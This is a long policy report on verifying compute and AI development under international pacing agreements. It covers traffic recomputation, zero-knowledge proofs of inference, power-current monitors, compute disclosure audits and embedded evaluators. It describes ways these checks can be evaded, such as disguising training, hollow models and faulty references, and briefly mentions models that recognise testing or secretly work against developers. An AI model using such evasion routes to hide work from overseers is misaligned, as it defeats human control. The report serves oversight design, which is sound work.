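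1. The overseer installs network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable without interrupting it, where requests enter the servers and replies leave them.
2. Each tap turns the traffic into hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. The overseer keeps the hashes and the operator keeps the traffic, so the operator has committed to a record that the overseer has not read.
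3. Later, the overseer picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching traffic to computers in a sealed room with no outside connections.
4. These computers confirm that the traffic fits the hashes, load the approved model, give it the recorded input and compare its reply with the recorded one.
5. Only the result of the comparison leaves the room, in a form that both sides agreed beforehand.

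The operator commits to its records before it knows which ones the overseer will pick, so it can't alter only those. Each side can put its own computers in the room, and if the two sets give different results, both sides know something is wrong.

A rerun can also differ from the original when nobody has cheated. Chips round their results, so the order of operations matters. If a chip keeps three digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but adding the two small numbers first gives 101. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held in May, gives this as one cause of mismatches. Another is that many models process each token with only some of their weights, and a rerun may use different ones.

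A tiny difference can change one word, and every later word depends on that one. Developers can force operations to run in a fixed order, which slows inference by around 5% or less, according to the available figures. The overseer can also feed the recorded reply back to the model one token at a time and check whether each token was a likely choice, so one early difference doesn't spoil the whole comparison.

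### How many records to rerun

Suppose a share f of the records is false, for instance because an unapproved model wrote the replies. If the overseer reruns n records at random, and every false one fails to match, its chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of false records | 100 reruns | 1,000 reruns | 10,000 reruns | Reruns for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 299 |
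| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 29,956 |

If a share f of the records is false, the overseer needs about 3 ÷ f reruns for a 95% chance of catching at least one false record. The total number of records hardly matters, so a busy site doesn't need a larger sample than a quiet one. Samples add up over time. If 0.1% of records were false, an overseer doing 100 reruns a day would have an even chance of catching one within a week and a 95% chance within a month.

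The overseer needs more reruns when there are more developers. If it spread 3,000 reruns evenly over thirty developers and one was cheating, only 100 would check that developer's records. If 0.1% of those records were false, the overseer would have less than a 10% chance of catching one. To have a 95% chance at each developer, it would need about 90,000 reruns in total.

False records are harder to detect if honest records sometimes fail to match too. Suppose 0.1% of honest records do. Thirty honest developers with 3,000 reruns each would then produce about 90 mismatches, all of which someone would have to investigate. A developer that had falsified another 0.1% of its records would have about six mismatches where an honest one had three, and that difference could easily be chance. To tell the two apart with a 5% risk of error in either direction, the overseer would need about 16,000 reruns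 per developer instead of 3,000. Reducing mismatches among honest records would therefore help more than buying a bigger rerun cluster.

Recomputation also covers only work that left a record. A chip could run other work when it would otherwise be idle and send nothing past a tap. The overseer can make this harder by filling the chip's spare memory with random data and requesting pieces of it at unpredictable times. A chip that had used that memory for a hidden model could not return the pieces in time. At the AViD workshop, Mauricio Baker of the research institute RAND outlined a proposal based on such memory checks. *AViD Workshop 2026* presents it as a possible way to avoid replacing or refitting data-centre hardware.

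### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that a particular model produced a particular reply to a particular prompt. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model, which works like a hash of its weights. For each reply, the developer expresses the whole computation as a huge set of equations and produces a proof that they all hold. The checker tests random combinations of the equations, arranged so that one false step would almost certainly make a test fail. The checker never sees the weights, and doesn't have to repeat the computation or trust the machine that did it.

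*Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a prototype called FlashProve and suggests that its proofs could help check compliance with pacing rules. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports how it performed on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Committing to the weights took about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 could then prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds.

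Proving a reply took about 72 times as much GPU time as producing it, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. This is a big improvement on zkLLM, a 2024 system that needed around 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model with up to 13 billion weights. But a developer that used 10,000 chips to serve customers would still need another 720,000 to prove every reply.

An overseer can check a random sample of replies rather than all of them. A sample of 3,000 replies of 1,024 tokens each contains about three million tokens. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could prove them in just under eight hours, and 24 processor cores could check the proofs in less than an hour. Rerunning the same sample would take about six and a half minutes of GPU time. Both workloads are trivial for a data centre, and the proofs remove the need for the sealed room and the trusted computers, so the 72-fold overhead is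 no longer a serious obstacle to sampled checks of inference.

The remaining obstacles are about what a proof covers. The operator chooses what to submit, so the overseer still needs taps or something similar to fix the list of replies before it draws the sample. A valid proof for one chip's output doesn't show what the chip next to it is doing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) also cites work showing that a "hollow" model that needs little computing can pass some proofs of inference, so a proof may not show how much computing the operator did.

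Software errors are also a practical worry. The FlashProve team proved its protocol sound in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. But Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that the written description, the Lean version and the running code match, so people still have to compare them by hand.

### Power sensing

Every operation on a chip uses electricity, which an outside meter can measure without relying on the operator's software. Chips also report their own power use and temperature. But in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out that the operator's software reads those sensors and could replay the readings from an innocent job. They instead clamped a current probe around the supply cables of a single Nvidia H200.

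Training is recognisable because the software keeps updating the weights, which never happens during inference. During an update, memory speed limits the arithmetic, so the current briefly drops. Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models not in its training data.

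They also tried four ways of making training look like inference, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. The classifier caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of these methods. For the hardest to detect, it caught 48% to 88%, and an extra rule raised this to at least 98%.

A classifier like this learns from examples of forbidden work, so it may miss a disguise that those examples don't include. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) describes software that instead learned only what permitted work looks like and flagged anything else.

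Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the electrical current drawn by one H200 chip running a small language model of 168 million weights. Detection software examined the recordings in five-second windows and flagged at least 99.9% of those that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also ran the software as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when it flagged three of five consecutive windows. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted inference, some only about five seconds long, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

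These are strong results for one chip, but a frontier run uses thousands, and Kimpson did not test one probe on several chips at once. Kimpson also did not adapt the disguises to the detector, as a determined government would. An alarm shows only that the work was undeclared. When the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but doesn't establish a violation.

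The method also depends on a good reference, which is the set of recordings of permitted work. Inspectors have to record every kind of work the operator declares. When Kimpson left the stage in which a model processes its prompt out of the reference, the monitor flagged every window of that stage. In a rougher test, a monitor using a short reference from one day flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. An overseer would notice mistakes like these because the monitor would raise alarms almost constantly.

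A faulty reference can also fail silently, which is more dangerous. With one badly assembled reference, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work. An operator could cause a similar failure by running training while inspectors were recording. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors watch the recordings being made, spread them over several sessions, and regularly test the monitor on known training that closely resembles permitted work.

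### False alarms from 100,000 chips

One alarm in 8.8 hours would be tolerable from a single chip. If 100,000 chips each raised false alarms at that rate, the overseer would receive

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,400 alarms an hour

If each took an inspector half an hour, the site would need 5,700 inspectors on duty around the clock.

But a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain. If false alarms occur independently and at a steady average rate, one alarm in 8.8 hours is consistent, at the 95% level, with true rates from about one in 350 hours to one in 1.6 hours. For 100,000 chips, that is about 290 to 63,000 false alarms an hour.

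The average also combines idle time with permitted inference. The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the one alarm came during that time. It ran permitted inference for only 0.475 hours, with no alarms. Kimpson calculates that this result is still compatible with up to 6.3 false alarms an hour, which would be 630,000 an hour across 100,000 busy chips. The test therefore provides very little evidence about the false alarm rate at a site that is busy serving customers.

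An overseer could reduce the load by looking for groups of alarms. A large training run uses thousands of chips together, so a real violation should set off many alarms within seconds. At 11,400 false alarms an hour, about ten would occur in any three seconds, so 1,000 at once would stand out. This only works if false alarms are unrelated. A developer that launched a new product before inspectors had recorded it might set off false alarms on every chip at the same moment.

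A larger test could establish the false-alarm rate. For an overseer to receive no more than ten false alarms a day from 100,000 chips, the rate would have to be at most one per 240,000 chip-hours. Testers could show this with 95% confidence by running 1,000 chips for 30 days, or about 720,000 chip-hours, without a false alarm. The largest developers already have the hardware for such a test, if they were willing to lend it.

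### How much hidden work fits in a power bill

Kimpson's monitor judges what kind of work a chip is doing from the moment-to-moment shape of its current. Kimpson, Baker and Graham instead use total energy to set an upper limit on how much work the chip could have done. They assume the operator chooses everything to its own advantage, so their results are much less favourable to the overseer.

The meter shows only a total, made up of the energy for declared work, the energy for any hidden work, and overheads such as cooling. Let D be the number of declared operations. Each takes between r_low and r_high units of energy, depending on how the chip performs it, and a hidden operation takes at least r_hidden. If S is the uncertainty about overheads, the energy allows at most this many hidden operations:

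[(r_high − r_low) × D + S] ÷ r_hidden

Suppose declared work fills half of a chip's capacity. Each declared operation uses between 0.6 and 1 unit of energy, each hidden operation uses 0.5 units, and the overseer knows the overheads exactly. Hidden work could then take up to 40% of the chip's capacity (0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.5). If the overseer reruns the declared work and finds that each operation uses between 0.98 and 1 unit, the limit falls to 2%.

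Kimpson and colleagues found that, in the worst case, a power reading from Nvidia A100 chips could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed one because chips perform some kinds of operation faster than others. That worst case may not be achievable in practice, but a schedule they constructed hid work equal to at least 0.41 of capacity. The limit fell to 0.059 of capacity when they also let the overseer rerun declared work and imposed every other restriction they considered.

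Even in this best case, if the same share applied to 100,000 H100s running at full speed for 90 days, about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP could go unexplained, which is just below California's threshold and nine times the European one. Total energy is therefore a useful cross-check on recomputation, but a poor way to enforce a threshold on its own.

### Hardware-enabled mechanisms

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into or attached to a chip that reports on, or limits, what the chip does. The most developed example is confidential computing, which recent Nvidia chips such as the H100 support. The chip encrypts its work and signs a statement identifying the software and model it has loaded. An overseer can check the signature remotely, without taps or a sealed room. In principle, a chip could also keep a signed count of its operations, which would show directly whether a developer had crossed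 a compute threshold.

The signature is only as trustworthy as the company that designed the chip and keeps its keys. An American overseer might trust Nvidia, but China would have reason not to, and the United States would have the same doubts about Huawei. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that confidential computing gives limited protection against someone who can physically attack the chip. Tamper-evident enclosures would help. Current versions of confidential computing are also generally unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Kimpson and colleagues say that trustworthy readings of a chip's activity would require protected channels and monitoring software that do not yet exist.

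Once an on-chip mechanism works, it scales better than any of the other methods, because a chipmaker designs it once and every owner gets it, whether there are three developers or thirty. But it would take time to spread. If every chip made from January 2027 had such a mechanism, and the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, 40% of the stock would still lack it after one year and 16% after two. Designing and testing a secure version would add years before that. An agreement that needed to start sooner would have to rely on equipment that inspectors can attach to existing sites.

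### Inference-only verification

The overseer could make its job easier by allowing monitored chips only to run approved models. It would then need to confirm that each output came from an approved model and that the chips could not have trained another, without having to understand the developer's training methods. This approach suits present methods. *AViD Workshop 2026* calls proving which model is running both technically tractable and commercially useful, since developers also want to know whether an intruder has tampered with their models.

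*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an online essay, argues for this approach and lists measures that could enforce it. One is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, which would erase a newly trained model before anyone could finish copying it to the servers that would run it. Another is to recompute outputs closely enough to keep hidden information below 0.01% of them. A site producing ten million tokens a second could then leak the equivalent of about 86 million tokens a day, and would need more than three years to leak 100 billion. The essay estimates that any one of its measures would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and that developers would need at least a year to find a way round them, if one exists.

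A year might be enough to prepare something better. But the estimate is a guess, and it leaves out the case that worried the signatories of the pacing statement, where AI rapidly speeds up research. The measures would also take about a year to install, so governments would have to start well before they needed the protection.

An inference-only rule has deeper problems. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, because the model attempts a task many times before the software updates its weights. An approved model could therefore do much of the work of training its successor without breaking the rule, leaving a smaller part for chips elsewhere. Approved models can also do AI research. An inference-only site could run thousands of them as researchers, and the better algorithms they developed would add to the software overhang.

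An inference-only rule is also stricter than a compute threshold or a cap on capabilities compute, both of which allow some training. Safety researchers also need to train models. If the overseer set aside other sites for permitted training, it would have to check the training there, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. Inference-only verification makes sense as an emergency measure, or for chips that a developer uses only to serve customers. If an agreement relied on it alone, the agreement would probably last only until someone found a way around it.

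### Verified training

To verify training, the overseer has to confirm that a developer trained its model as declared and used no more compute than it reported. The developer would commit to its training code and data, and save the state of the model at regular intervals. The overseer would then pick some intervals at random, repeat the training from the saved state at the start of each, and check whether the result matches the next saved state.

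Suppose a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 90 days on 16,000 H100s and is divided into one-minute intervals. A trusted cluster of 64 chips would need about four hours to repeat one interval. To have a 95% chance of catching a false declaration that affected 1% of the intervals, the overseer would need to repeat 299 of them. This would take only 0.23% of the original compute, but it would occupy the 64 chips for about seven weeks.

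Saving the model every minute is less practical. Each saved state of a model with a trillion weights could take up ten terabytes or more, which adds up to over a million terabytes in 90 days. Saving hourly would cut storage to a sixtieth, but the overseer would have to repeat about 13% of the run for the same chance of detection. The small cluster also has to reproduce the large one's rounding, because any difference carries over into every later step. Changing one piece of software can break an exact match, and developers change their software constantly.

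Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for a trusted cluster, but they are further from practical use for training. If they had the same 72-fold overhead as FlashProve, proving the whole run would take the equivalent of 7.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than seven times the largest estimate for any model so far. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions two research groups working on proofs of narrower facts, such as how much compute a training run used, and lists checking training as a direction for future research.

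Verifying training also exposes more of what developers most want to protect. Checking inference in a sealed room requires the weights and a few prompts, while checking training there also requires the data and methods. Even a perfect check would not show what a job was for, which matters under a cap on capabilities compute. To determine a job's purpose, the overseer needs company records and auditors.

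### What the pilots have shown

Two companies are building test systems. One is Amodo, a hardware engineering firm. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps on a rack of H200s with DiFR, a way of comparing outputs despite small numerical differences. Amodo is also working on memory wipes and power analysis, and it provided the H200 for Kimpson's recordings and for Gargiulo and Kulp's.

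Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. This is better than having inventors test their own devices. Amodo describes both projects as work in progress and gives no detection or false-alarm rates for either. So far the projects have shown that engineers can attach the equipment to real servers, but not that it would catch a developer trying to cheat.

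In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) start from pessimistic assumptions about how difficult verification is. They argue that investing in verification now can affect which agreements are politically possible later. Having verification ready within a few years therefore depends partly on governments funding the work before they agree on a rule.

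How hard it is to check what a chip is doing depends partly on how sensitive the work is. Confidential computing can already support credible claims about less sensitive computations, at a limited scale. Training a leading model is among the most sensitive computations, and both the developer and its government would want much stronger protection before letting a foreign inspector's equipment near it.

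The methods also have to work on thousands of chips at once, at many sites, and against people with the money and time to study them. If one team could equip a large data centre in two weeks, ten teams would need about ten months to equip the world's roughly 215 large sites. Inspectors would also have to return to each site that used power sensing whenever a developer introduced a new kind of work there, because the monitor would otherwise flag it as a violation.

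## Auditing a developer from the inside

Two jobs can run similar code on the same chips for different purposes. One team might train a small model to catch other models cheating in tests, while another trains an almost identical model to pick the best training data for the company's next product. The power readings would look alike, and a rerun would confirm that both jobs ran as declared. Someone has to read the plans and question the people who wrote them to find out that only the first job is safety research.

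People with access can also judge whether a safety test's result is misleading. A correct score can mislead if the company tested a weaker version of the model, left out bad runs or failed to notice that the model had recognised that it was being tested. People with access can also check whether a promised safeguard is switched on. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of checking whether a company's monitors cover every place where it uses its models. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, adds that outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development.

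Access doesn't guarantee understanding. OpenAI's own employees had plenty of access in May 2026, when one team noticed some of the agents' activity. The leaders who dealt with the later outage still missed its significance. An outside evaluator would at least have been responsible for asking about it, and could have reported it to someone other than OpenAI's managers.

### A compute disclosure, step by step

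Verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD) would make some of these internal checks routine. Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, the company keeps a database with an entry for every workload. Each entry lists the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time window, and details that depend on the kind of work.

| Workload | What else the log records |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code, datasets, the agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents it started |
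| Serving customers | Customer's account, model, amount of text, and whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | Staff account, model, amount of text, and any research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, amount of text, and the workloads under watch |

The links between jobs let an auditor trace each job to its origin, which matters because AI agents now start many jobs themselves. The log also keeps transcripts of what users and models wrote, except where a customer's contract forbids the company from storing them. For those customers, the auditor must rely on indirect evidence of what the model was doing.

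The company then converts the hours to a common unit. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips on research and 1,000 H100s for customers, all day and night. A TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so research takes 2.3 ÷ 3.3, or about 70%, of the developer's compute, even though it takes only half of the chip-hours. The company has to publish its conversion ratios, since a favourable ratio could make a category look smaller without any change to the log.

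Next, software and human reviewers sort the workloads into capabilities work and everything else. The company also estimates how much hardware was idle, including spare machines kept ready, equipment out of service and new, unused racks. In Larsen and Dean's example, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research and another 2% to customers whose conversations feed into training, so the true capabilities share is 66%.

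The company would publish these figures regularly, for example every two weeks, along with its methods, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and an estimate of the error. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random with a higher chance for projects that use more compute.

That sample can detect mislabelled projects more reliably than its size suggests. Suppose a tenth of the compute in the sampled category is really capabilities work. A sample of 30 then has a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If reviewers recognise only one in five such projects, the chance of catching any drops to 45%, but over six reports, or about three months, it rises to 97%. This assumes that reviewers have an independent chance of recognising a mislabelled project each time, but a project with a convincing cover story might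 fool them every time.

An outside auditor checks the disclosure. Lifland divides this work into confirming that the compute the auditor can see is split as the company claims, and that the company isn't using other compute the auditor can't see. To check the split, the auditor could compare log entries with the records of the software that assigns jobs to chips, then question the owners of a random sample of entries. To look for hidden compute, the auditor would have to go beyond the log and check cloud invoices and a chip register like the one MIRI proposes.

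Larsen and Dean want companies to publish their figures through a channel with penalties for false statements. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers and move to financial disclosures or direct regulation as soon as possible. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the figures much more carefully themselves, because they won't want to sign a false statement by accident.

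### What a 6% error means

A company under a cap on capabilities compute would have a strong motive to misreport. It might label capabilities work as something else or use outside compute that never enters the log. Some staff might also hide work from the company's own leaders. Larsen and Dean's 6% error estimate therefore assumes auditing measures beyond the basic version.

The 6% describes how far off the disclosed split could be, not the chance that a lie goes undetected. It is most naturally read as a share of all the company's compute, in which case a developer that reported 20% for capabilities could be using at most 26%. If it were instead a share of the reported category, the maximum would be 21.2%, so any rule that relied on the estimate would first have to specify which definition it used. The estimate also comes from an argument about how the audit would work, rather than from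 a trial at a company trying to cheat.

Six per cent of a large fleet is still a lot of compute. For OpenAI, which had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it is roughly 104,000. Running for 90 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, those chips would perform about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about three times California's threshold. An audit this accurate could show that a developer had moved most of its compute away from capabilities research, but it could not rule out a single forbidden training run.

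### What Anthropic has published

No company has to make such disclosures yet, but Anthropic has volunteered something similar. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three measures and gave a snapshot of each: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. It expects the numbers to change if companies coordinate on pacing.

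Unlike Kaplan's later disclosure about the size of training runs, the September measures show how Anthropic divides its resources, which is what VCAD would track. But they are a single snapshot, so they don't show whether the company moves work between categories from one fortnight to the next, and Anthropic chose the categories. The company plans to have embedded evaluators monitor these metrics, which would provide an independent check.

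Knowing what percentage of its compute a developer spends on an activity doesn't reveal the amount unless the total is also known. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had between 0.84 and 1.72 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the company devoted 64% of its compute to capabilities research, as in Larsen and Dean's example, that share could be anywhere from 540,000 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

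### METR's six staff at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, and on 15 October the company announced that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices and the use of internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto the team's findings. The company can, however, require the team to redact certain sensitive information.

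Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants the public to be able to hold it to account, but some of the relevant information would help malicious users or competitors, so evaluators see that information and publish their conclusions. The company says evaluators need expertise and shouldn't hold its shares. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and has begun talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access to models and free use of them.

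METR published its first findings from this access on 5 November. AP (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, say that redactions had affected them, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

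Anthropic's reason for the redactions is fair, since publishing the details might have intensified the race that pacing is meant to calm. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement, and METR itself says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. A government overseer could read the full version without making it public, which neither the press nor a rival company can do.

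One dispute about the report shows why an overseer would want evaluators and compute records together. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, notes that METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI itself. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more chips, and that counting those chips brings AI's share below half. He uses a model in which

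speed of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If effective labour and research compute both double, progress becomes twice as fast, but doubling compute alone would make it about 1.37 times as fast. Audited figures for research compute would help to show how much of a speed-up came from compute. The answer also affects policy, because on this model a cap that cut research compute by a factor of 4.4 would roughly halve the speed of progress.

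### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access" there too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research and METR, which test models; Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave; and Goodfire, which makes tools for examining models' inner workings.

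| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of monitoring is planned | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
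| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will also publish findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions. OpenAI approves the individual staff, pays for computing, and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings.

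The most serious restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. The models behind the Hugging Face incident were research models that OpenAI never meant to release, so under these terms the public would learn nothing about such models from Transluce's report. The board committee would learn the results, and any response would depend on the committee.

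Apollo can't publish anything based on talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an explanation from Apollo quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but an unfavourable finding isn't sufficient grounds for redaction. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

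None of this matches what Altman promised, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). An evaluator would learn from those messages about problems that nobody had written up. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but he calls it an apparent retreat from the September pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

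### Why bank supervisors have more power

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. The two are similar mostly in that they work inside the organization they examine. An American national bank can't turn its examiners away, and they can question its officers under oath. The bank also pays for its supervision through fees to the federal agency that employs the examiners, but this gives it little influence because it can't withhold the fees or choose another agency. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, but Anthropic can end METR's access.

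Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that supervisors are inside banks only because the law requires it, and that monitoring without legal force doesn't work. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he predicts that an evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the pay would eventually apply for a job there. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, says METR has too few staff and isn't meaningfully independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges writes that an accountant with ties that close would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

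In an earlier forum post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its work at Anthropic goes much further than what it did then, but still gives it no power to compel anyone.

Karpf's historical example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. The example supports his point about money, since Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for other services. It fits his argument about government less well, because American law already required Enron to have an outside audit, and the company chose and paid the auditor. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a regulator for auditors and restricting the other services they could sell to the companies they audited. A law that only required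 AI developers to hire evaluators would repeat the mistake of letting companies choose and pay their own auditors.

Legal power isn't enough either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Its supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time.

The critics are right that a voluntary evaluator can't be the final safeguard, but that is a weaker argument against having evaluators now. From METR's report, the public learned of a finding about the speed of Anthropic's research, and that Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence for it. Without METR, the public would have had only the company's word. OpenAI's protocols also include disclosure of conflicts and cool-off periods, which are a common remedy when evaluators move to the companies they assess. American law, for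 instance, bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they examined until a year after they leave their agency.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what no evaluator thought to ask about. They also know when a project's official description is false, which is the hardest thing for a VCAD auditor to discover. The chance that somebody speaks up rises with the number of people who know. If each person who knows about a concealed project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 200 people has an 87% chance of exposure that year and a project with ten has about a 10% chance. Overseers will need this check most as AI agents take over more research, but it may weaken then because fewer people will need to know about any one project.

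People who speak up risk their jobs and sometimes a lot of money. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to agree never to criticise the company, or else lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI abandoned the practice after the report.

California's SB 53 now bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal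 reporting channel.

The law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices mislabelled training runs would have to rely on California's general protections for people who report illegal acts. METR's staff would probably not qualify either, because Anthropic doesn't employ them. The rule also applies only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so more efficient training lets developers of capable models fall outside it. The EU's protections are wider. Its whistleblower directive covers contractors as well as employees, and the AI Act extends the directive to reports of breaches of the Act.

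Employees might naturally confide in an embedded evaluator, but OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo discourages this. NPR reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more employees, but someone who wants to report a manager is unlikely to approach them if the company will be notified. An overseer would need its own confidential channel, with legal protection for anyone who uses it, including staff of cloud companies and evaluators.

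### From five developers to forty

METR's team gives a starting point for estimating how many people this would take. Suppose every developer needs six full-time evaluators, as Anthropic has now. Under VCAD, each developer would also publish 26 disclosures a year, each covering 30 sampled projects, for a total of 780. If an auditor needs two working days to check a project and works 220 days a year, checking them all would take about seven more people per developer.

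| Staffing | 5 developers | 40 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Six evaluators at each | 30 | 240 |
| Six evaluators and seven auditors at each | 65 | 520 |
| Thirteen at the five largest, three at each of the others | 65 | 170 |

These figures are probably too low. They leave out managers, security staff, translators and the people who would inspect chips. Also, METR's six are writing risk assessments, which is a smaller job than watching a company continuously. Moving evaluators to a different company every two years would reduce the risk of divided loyalties. But if each needed three months to learn a new company's systems, they would spend an eighth of their time learning, and the 520 would rise to almost 600.

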